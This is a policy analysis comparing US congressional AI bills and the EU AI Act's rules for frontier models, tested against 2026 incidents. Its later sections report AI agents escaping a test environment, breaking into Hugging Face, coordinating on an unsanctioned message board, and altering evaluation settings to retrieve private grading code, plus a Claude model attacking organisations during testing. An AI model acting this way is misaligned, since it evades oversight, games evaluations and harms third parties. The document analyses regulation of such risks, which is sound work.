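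The statute would prevent some of what happened to the centre in 2025 and 2026, but not all of it. A president could no longer change the centre's legal name or abolish its listed duties by order. But the commerce secretary would still appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so the firing in April could happen again. So could the pause in publication, because the director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to. The bill would guarantee the director a place in any multi-agency White House process on AI policy, a guarantee the centre lacked when the White House prepared the June order. It would also let the director send recommendations directly to the National Security Council.

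### Three new risks

Suppose a developer's next model can find and combine flaws in power-grid software that no human expert had noticed. The bill handles this case well. Its clause on voluntary evaluations explicitly includes cybersecurity, and its definition can cover a system because of its capabilities, however little computation its training took. The annual report would give Congress a warning. The main weakness is that the developer could refuse a test. The NSA would also apply its own definition of a covered model under the executive order, and the bill has no rule for reconciling the two definitions.

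The case is harder if a model escapes its developer's control, copies itself to outside computers and keeps working there. Nobody is misusing the model, and none of the seven listed threats covers this behaviour. The centre would have to rely on its general duty to measure risks, its authority to assess any "flaw" that results from AI systems, and the catch-all clause. Together these would probably justify an investigation. Obernolte thinks the subject belongs to the centre. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, he said the loss of control showed the urgency of the centre's mission, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

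The House Science Committee's amendments also help. According to the record of its June 25 meeting, members added standards for AI agents, research on how to interpret models, and assessment of trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves. But developers would not have to tell the centre about an escape, so it might first hear of one from a journalist or a victim.

Large-scale manipulation fits the bill's text worst. A popular chatbot might gradually make millions of users more dependent on it and more hostile to a political group, because this keeps them talking. If a foreign government had arranged this, the centre could investigate it as "malign foreign activity". If an American company's training methods had caused it, staff could use only the general duty to measure risks, the authority to test any relevant system, and the catch-all. The director could argue that the effect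 on elections was a national security risk, but it would be a stretch to say the same of lonely teenagers' dependence on the chatbot. An amendment to add child safety assessments would have given the centre a clearer basis for part of this work, but its sponsor withdrew it.

For escape and manipulation, the bill mostly permits the director to act, so a director could leave a subject alone without breaking the law. Courts would have little reason to intervene, so the choice would depend on the director's interests, the secretary's wishes and the budget. The annual report must describe the centre's goals and priorities, which would at least let Congress notice what was missing.

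### Other versions of the centre's purpose

Two other proposals from 2026 describe the same body differently. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in February with Senator Cantwell and two others. Under that bill, the centre's purpose would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) on June 2. The draft later led to the FRONTIER Act.

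| | Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Measure risks, help share information, support US leadership | Ensure US leadership, speed up secure adoption, secure US technology, measure and mitigate national security risks, spread best practices |
| Listed tasks | 17 | 6, plus a catch-all | 27 |
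| Main opening for new risks | The list of functions is open | The list of risks is open, and the director updates the key definition | A general duty to research the risks of advanced AI |
| Power over companies | None | None | Licenses the auditors of frontier developers and refers cases to the attorney general |
| Authorised money per year | None in the centre's section | $20 million | $100 million, plus fees |
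| Expiry | None in the centre's section | After 5 years | After 3 years |

The Senate bill has the narrowest purpose but a long list of miscellaneous functions. They range from attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses to listing occupations that need more training. Such a long list can be a poor guide because it doesn't tell a small staff what to do first. Under the bill, the centre could study an escaped model while developing best practices for testing, but investigating a particular escape would fit the purpose less well.

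The draft by Obernolte and Trahan includes most of the Senate bill's list and adds much more. It is the most explicit of the three about loss of control, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading control" of its developer or user. That definition requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so gradual manipulation would usually fall outside it. The draft also gives the centre the largest role in promoting AI, since the centre would have to speed up adoption while licensing the auditors who check whether developers are managing AI's dangers.

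H.R. 9363 covers new risks in a few words, while the other two might cover them through one of their many listed tasks.

### More duties than money

The centre received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to the Associated Press. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, about a quarter of the British figure, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

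Obernolte said the funding in his own bill was insufficient. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would give the centre slightly more than the British institute, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Roll Call reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase. The committee added three subjects to the centre's work that day and put off the funding increase.

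Staffing has a similar problem. The bill would let the centre pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary, outside the normal civil service rules, but only 15 of them. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to lift the cap of 15 too. These experts would have to work on cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, AI agents, foreign models and the annual forecast. With so few of them, the centre would have to take experts off a risk that Congress had named to work on a new one.

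One response is to give the centre less to do. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, argued at the January hearing that it should concentrate on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards. He thinks good standards will let many industries adopt AI. This is a reasonable argument for a small body. NIST has long experience with standards, companies adopt them voluntarily, and one good test method can help thousands of users the centre could never visit. But a useful standard for testing AI agents is hard to write without testing agents, and standards usually take longer to agree on than developers take to release a new model.

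Obernolte emphasised evaluation instead, because it would give the regulators of particular industries a set of tools. His bill only partly supports that aim, because a regulator could use the centre's test methods but could not regulate a company using information the company had given the centre.

By July Kratsios was speaking more favourably about testing. He told Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", though he did not name a sum, and that it needed to recruit talented people temporarily to evaluate models. The two men now seem to disagree more about emphasis than about whether the centre should test models.

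### The bill's prospects

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 on June 18, 2026, and the committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page for the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after that. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins on January 3, 2027.

*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that Obernolte hoped to get his summer AI legislation through the House before late November. It describes a centre with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Those figures match the draft Great American AI Act, not H.R. 9363 as the committee received it, so Obernolte may have meant that larger package.

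Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That need not hurt the prospects of a statutory centre, since every Democrat who voted in committee supported it and Lofgren wanted to spend more. The White House has less reason to resist this bill than one that regulates developers. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and in September signed a largely voluntary accord with the heads of leading AI companies. Kratsios has called a law for the centre an important part of the administration's AI agenda. But the new majority may decide that a centre without power over developers is too little after the incidents of 2026.

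## US bills for an AI regulator, tested against a real incident

Unlike H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would give the government strong powers over companies. The commerce secretary could stop a company from training, releasing or even privately using a model, but only to prevent a few listed kinds of disaster.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Their June draft already listed loss of control as a danger, so the breach is a fair test of how well the drafters anticipated the risks.

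### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The bill applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion calculations a second, would need about a month to do that many.

Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer, whatever their revenue. Heavier duties depend on revenue and AI development spending, both measured over the previous 36 months.

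| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

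A well-funded start-up would therefore have to report incidents from the day it started training a model above the threshold, even if it had no product to sell.

### A closed list of dangers

Most of the bill's stronger powers depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

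- give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill has no fourth item for other dangers of similar size. Suppose a model runs 10,000 separate frauds that cost the victims $200,000 each. The total is $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near the limit, so the risk would count only if a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. A stock market crash caused by a model might not count either, because the bill excludes falls in share value from property damage. As in the June draft, gradual harms would usually not count.

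The bill is fairly flexible about how developers control the listed dangers, but officials could not add to the list. The bill gives rulemaking power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes that power as "narrow". Within 180 days, the under secretary would have to issue rules on the minimum contents of safety frameworks, on licensing verifiers, and on which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. The under secretary would review the framework rules every year and could tighten them as methods improved.

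### A threshold that officials could only raise

The under secretary also "may by regulation increase" the bill's computing, revenue and spending thresholds. Nothing in the text lets anyone lower them, and the review required every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a developer today needs 8 × 10²⁶ calculations to train a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen, and better training methods halve that amount every year. After t years the developer needs

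8 × 10²⁶ / 2ᵗ

The compute required falls to 4 × 10²⁶ after one year, 2 × 10²⁶ after two and 10²⁶ after three. From then on, anyone could train an equally dangerous model without the law applying to it, because the bill covers only models above 10²⁶. The under secretary could foresee this, since the bill directs officials to account for more efficient training and to choose the threshold that best captures dangerous models. But officials could only raise the threshold, which would exclude more of those models.

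An emergency order would not help much, because it too has to start with a frontier model. It would also cover smaller models later trained largely on the outputs of a model already under an order, but it could not cover a small model that a developer had built independently.

Allowing increases is sensible because, as computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies will cross the 10²⁶ threshold with models that endanger nobody, and raising it would spare them the paperwork. Companies below the threshold also know that only Congress can bring them under the law. A regulator with the power to move the threshold both ways could still exempt harmless models, and could also cover companies now below it without a new act of Congress.

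Another solution is to define coverage by what a model can do, as H.R. 9363 would for the federal centre. A separate bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have the Commerce Department designate models that meet capability thresholds, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity, including attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. This approach ties coverage more closely to the danger, but a developer may not know whether the law applies until someone has tested the model.

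### Licensed verifiers

Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the under secretary. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a private body would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death. Paul Tucker's criteria for delegation would leave such choices to elected politicians.

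The bill does more to keep the verifiers' methods up to date than to update the list of risks. Applicants for a licence must explain how their tests will keep pace with the technology, and the under secretary must revoke a licence if new technology makes a verifier's methods obsolete. If a model develops new abilities that undermine an earlier favourable report, the verifier has seven days to submit a new report.

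The verifiers would assess only catastrophic risk. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that this is too narrow. They point out that an employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an independent check. They want verifiers to examine products in use as well as the models behind them. The authors work for organizations that promote independent evaluation, so they have some interest in a larger role for it. But they would let lawmakers, rather than verifiers, choose which risks matter.

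The developer would choose and pay its verifier. To address this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and requires an annual report by Congress's audit office on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary can suspend all or part of a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary judgement that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, and the government bears the burden of proof.

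The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The word "imminent" restricts this power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, any catastrophic risk that exists today is present, even if the disaster might be years away. A court would probably expect more urgency, but the wording leaves this open to dispute.

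A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have verifiers. For other developers, the under secretary would review incident reports, and the bill has no rule about when to pass a report on to the secretary. Even after a warning, the secretary could decide to do nothing.

### An office created in one line

Critics of the July text noticed that it does little to set up the office that would run all this. The bill mentions the under secretary in only one line of the definitions, which says the commerce secretary makes the appointment. The president and the Senate have no role, and there is no fixed term. The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire experts. The office can charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The June draft had given most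 of this work to the existing federal AI centre, with $100 million a year.

The criticism is fair. The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules while recruiting a staff, probably at ordinary government pay. In 1969, the US Atomic Energy Commission's regulators had clear legal powers but too few people to use them well.

Trahan responded on November 19 with an outline of a revised bill. It would create an Office of AI Security with a Senate-confirmed head, and add corrective orders and reports of near misses. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, developers would also have to disclose when they let AI systems do most of the work of building new models, a process called recursive self-improvement, and auditors would check it.

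Corrective orders could fill a gap. Under the July text, a verifier can recommend changes and the developer must describe its response, but the developer faces no clear penalty for refusing to make them. Unless the danger is imminent, the government has few options between a recommendation and a shutdown. How much a corrective order would add depends on what must happen before the office can issue one, and Trahan has not yet published the bill text.

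The revision also changes how federal law would affect the states. The July bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. If Congress had left a danger off its list, a state could not require developers to disclose or audit it either. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that Trahan now proposes a federal floor, which would let stricter state laws stand. States could then add a missing risk while Congress debated it.

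### Two narrower bills and a broader framework

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) with Moran on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Companies would have 15 days to report such an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day.

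Lieu's bill sets two tests for coverage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The computing used to train the system must be worth over $100 million at American cloud prices, and a company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If the second test applies to each model separately, a newly released model would not be covered, because it had no income the year before. The first test has a weakness similar to that of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, since it would stop covering dangerous models once the computing needed to train them costs less than $100 million.

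The American AI Security Act would add a compulsory review by the National Security Agency before a model is released. Its sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, MeriTalk reports. Developers would have to submit the model with information about its training, safety tests and release plans, and submit it again after a substantial change. To protect developers from delay, the bill would let them release the model if the agency missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency could lose its veto.

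Senator Cantwell's framework has the broadest list of dangers, and it names escapes from test environments separately from loss of control. An escape is an event, so nobody would have to estimate how many people it might kill before deciding that the list covered it. But the framework only describes what a law should cover, and someone still has to write the statutory language, with definitions and limits.

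### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI said publicly that the breach occurred during an internal test that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", meaning it asks them to find and use security flaws. The test used an unreleased model.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI has also described an episode on July 19 in which five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

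### Would the bills have covered it?

The harm was far below the FRONTIER Act's limits. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

But the FRONTIER Act has a second, looser definition for reporting. A "critical safety incident" includes "loss of control" of a frontier model, with no minimum harm. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the under secretary once it had good reason to believe this had happened. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that it had told the agents to attack computers and they had merely attacked the wrong ones. That argument looks weak when hundreds of agents have left the test and coordinated on an unapproved message board. Still, a drafter could rule it out by adding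 one sentence saying that leaving a test environment counts as loss of control.

The bill applies to models "made available or used" in commerce, so whether it covers an unreleased model depends on whether internal testing counts as use. It arguably does. Other clauses support this reading, because they require large developers to report on risks from internal use and let the secretary suspend that use.

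The bill's exception for evaluations would not have excused OpenAI either. It applies only when a model deceives its developer in a test the developer designed to provoke deception. Loss of control is a separate item on the list and has no such exception.

An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that might happen, so the government would not have had to wait for a disaster. The secretary could have argued that a model whose agents break into one company while trying to understand a test might do $1 billion of damage next time. Stolen data could count towards that figure, because the bill includes intangible property. OpenAI would have replied that it had found the problem and could contain it. The outcome would have depended on technical evidence that the government did not have in July.

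The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not cover the incident, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. There are two reasons: the Act covers only systems that companies offer to others, and an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Lieu could argue that the break-in itself took place on Hugging Face's computers, which were not part of any test. A judge might accept that, but the incident began during a test.

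Under Gottheimer's bill, OpenAI would have needed a review only before it released the model. The National Security Agency might then have learned how good the model was at hacking, but the attack would already have been over.

| Proposal | Was the harm large enough? | Was the unreleased model covered? | Did an exception for testing exclude it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, incident report | Yes, loss of control needs no minimum harm | Probably, through "used" | No | A report within 72 hours |
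| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | No, but a risk of much greater harm could be enough | Probably | No | Open to dispute |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Coverage probably fails first | Probably not | Probably | No report and no shutdown order |
| American AI Security Act | The review looks at capabilities, not past harm | Only when release approaches | The review does not depend on an incident | A review after the attack |
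| Cantwell's framework | The list names escape itself | It names escapes from test environments | No | On the list, with powers left to a future bill |

A report to the under secretary would not have told the public much, because the FRONTIER Act makes incident reports confidential. State attorneys general could ask to receive them, but Congress would get only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting by January 2028. Yet Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsors the bill, called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

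The office could also have done little to investigate on its own, because the bill gives it no power to demand documents or question staff about an incident. OpenAI is almost certainly a very large developer, so the under secretary could have ordered an extra assessment by a verifier. With a smaller developer, the office would have had to rely mostly on what the company chose to include in its report.

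### The case for tight definitions

The gaps in these bills are partly deliberate, and some have good reasons. A statute that names the power, the dangers and the size of the harm gives the government a strong defence if a company invokes the major questions doctrine. The FRONTIER Act also includes prison sentences, and American judges can strike down criminal laws that are too vague to give fair warning, so an offence that depended on "any serious risk from AI" would be easy to challenge. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said in March that an approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", Broadband Breakfast reported.

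Companies also want to know whether a law will cover them before they spend billions of dollars on training. A computing threshold is crude, but a developer can calculate in advance whether its model will cross the line. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 panel at which Schruers said that differing state definitions of AI products would create uncertainty and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. He speaks for technology companies, and his argument supports a uniform definition more than a narrow one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI" and replied that states need room to respond as the technology changes.

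The strongest reason for a narrow definition may be the danger of political misuse. Under the FRONTIER Act, a cabinet secretary whom the president can fire could switch off a company's main product. With a looser definition, the secretary might threaten a developer whose chatbot criticised the president, and claim that the chatbot threatened public order. The list of three routes makes that much harder. So does a clause that makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to repeat the June 2026 export directive against two Anthropic models would need another justification.

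Even a tight definition doesn't fully protect a company, because courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A secretary with a weak case could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days, which is a long time in this industry. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a similar closed list, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. Anthropic has an interest in this safeguard because it would be subject to the law, but the safeguard would protect its competitors equally. The drawback is that an escaped agent can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare court filings.

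All of this supports precise limits on the power to stop a model, but it gives much weaker support for limiting what developers must report. A company that reports an incident unnecessarily loses a few hours of staff time, and a secretary can't easily use a confidential report for political ends. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this difference by requiring reports of loss of control without setting a minimum level of harm. The AI Kill Switch Act applies its testing exception to reporting, where an exception is hardest to defend because developers are most likely to discover during tests that a model can escape.

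### Congress in December 2026

None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the FRONTIER Act's introduction and its referral to two House committees. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, wanted a committee vote in September and new wording on keeping models contained, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu says Congress could pass it before the session ends on January 3.

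The election has changed who can decide what goes into federal AI legislation. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not endorsed her revisions. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, is writing a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He has said he would reject federal rules that prevent states from going further. Members of both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, with Moran as one of its three chairs. It plans to help write AI bills and to assess the causes when an AI system malfunctions.

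Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain because government is divided. President Trump could veto any bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. If every member voted and Democrats stayed united, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill with Obernolte's backing would be more likely to win those Republican votes, which gives Trahan a reason to keep some of the limits that Obernolte wrote into the July text.

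## The EU AI Office and a law the Commission can amend

The FRONTIER Act would let American officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets the European Commission move a similar threshold in either direction. The Commission, which is the EU's executive and proposes new EU laws, can also bring a single model under the stricter rules without changing the threshold.

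### An office inside the Commission

The EU AI Office is legally one of the Commission's functions and has no separate legal existence. Any reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. The Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems.

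Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also notify the Commission, test for and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

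Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the Office's "first tool of choice", followed by formal powers if discussions are not enough.

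### A definition without a list of dangers

Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk mainly by what could be harmed. The risk must come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and be able to spread widely. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition specifies no weapon or minimum number of deaths, so it can cover gradual manipulation, which the American definitions of catastrophic risk would usually miss.

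High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises as models improve, so a model can fall below it and still be dangerous. If one of the best models of 2026 can help design a pathogen, a 2029 model with the same ability will be just as dangerous but may be far from the most advanced.

A computing threshold fills part of this gap. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the argument must be based on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's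 Legal Edge, 2025).

### Four named risks and a search for others

The definition is so open that a company could struggle to know what to test for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show another way that they comply with the Act. Most of the relevant providers have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, though Meta refused in 2025.

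The code's safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess for their most advanced models:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must then look for other systemic risks. A company lists the ways its model could harm the interests named in Article 3, drawing on what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents. It decides which are systemic, and must analyse and reduce those just as it does the four named risks. For example, a company might have to add emotional dependence on its chatbot as a danger to public health. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began, the Commission's summary of what providers must address listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four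 named risks.

Companies must address at least the named risks, and the search also requires them to deal with dangers that the drafters missed. The search's weakness is that companies do it themselves, and each risk they find means more work for them. The AI Office can challenge a poor search because signatories must send it a report on each model. The Office also watches for new risks itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Office briefed its advisory forum on incidents and on AI systems that automate AI research.

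### What can change without a new law

The Commission can amend parts of the AI Act by delegated act, a measure that changes or supplements an EU law within limits the law sets. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the computing threshold this way when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary. There is no deadline, and the Commission judges when a change is necessary.

The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote, can each block a delegated act. They have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. The act takes effect if neither objects in time, or sooner if both say before the deadline that they won't object.

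The threshold would lose little of its usefulness even over the full six months. If better training methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, they cut it by about 29% in six months. The Food and Drug Administration's slow move to cover e-cigarettes suggests that delay is more likely before the six months begin, while the Commission gathers evidence and consults national experts.

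Article 7 gives the Commission a similar power over "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, which must meet safety and fairness requirements. It can add uses at least as risky as those already listed, but only within eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. It could probably add AI tutors that teach young children without a teacher, but it could not add AI companions that children use at home, because they belong to none of the eight areas.

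| Change | Who decides | Who can stop it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put one model under the systemic-risk rules | The Commission | Nobody beforehand, but the provider can go to court | No set period |
| Move the computing threshold or change the criteria for designating a model | The Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council | Up to 6 months after the Commission adopts the act |
| Add a high-risk use in an existing area | The Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council | The same |
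| Add a named risk to the code | The AI Office and the code's drafters | Companies can decline to sign | No set period |
| Add a new area or ban a practice | Parliament and Council, after a Commission proposal | Either of them | About 8 months for the 2026 amendments |

For changes that need a new law, Article 112 of the AI Act sets a timetable of reviews. Once a year, the Commission must consider whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need amending. By August 2, 2028, it must also report on whether to add new areas to the high-risk list and whether the AI Office has enough power. These reports make gaps in the law harder to overlook, but Parliament and the Council don't have to act on them.

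Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law can let the Commission change only its "non-essential elements". When the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Council decision on patrolling sea borders in 2012, it explained that essential elements are those that require political choices. The rule resembles the American major questions doctrine, which Congress can usually satisfy by writing clearly. It is stricter in one respect, because the EU's legislature cannot delegate an essential choice however clearly it writes. A law could probably let the Commission adjust a computing threshold for a stated purpose, but it probably could not let the Commission ban any AI practice it considers dangerous.

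The Commission's delegated power to amend the law lasts for five years from August 1, 2024. It renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

### A hazard below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a language model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold, and energy firms use it as an agent to trade electricity. Researchers discover that copies of the model at rival firms have learned to hold back power at the same times, bringing the grid close to blackouts. None of the four named risks clearly covers this.

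1. The model already counts as general-purpose, because the Commission's guidelines set that line at 10²³ operations for models that generate language, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains. The company therefore has to document it, but has no duty to look for systemic risks.
2. A scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel consists of 60 independent experts whose appointment ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported in June. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it needs reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, and the alert must set out the facts and the reasons.
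3. The AI Office informs a board of member states' representatives and can then demand documents from the company.
4. The Commission decides whether to designate the model as one with systemic risk. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, computation, autonomy, access to tools and number of users.
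5. After designation, the company must evaluate the model, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require specific safeguards or have the model withdrawn.

Designation is the hardest step, because the criteria mostly measure how powerful or widespread a model is. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. If 12,000 firms used the trading model, the Commission would have a fairly simple case, but if only 300 did, the Commission would have to rely on the model's autonomy and tools. The company could reply that a mid-sized model falls far short of the best ones. The Commission could add evidence of actual harm to the criteria by delegated act, but that could take months.

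The Commission might also not act on the alert, since it "may" designate the model but has no deadline or duty to do so. If it does designate the model, the European Commission's *Article 52* lets the company request a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons. A specialised model that only designs proteins could not be designated, however dangerous it was, because the power covers only general-purpose models.

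### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal discussions.

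The Commission then turned to the summer's escapes, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On September 11 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The scientific panel met on October 9, and that month the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents.

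Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had announced no fine or recall over the escapes.

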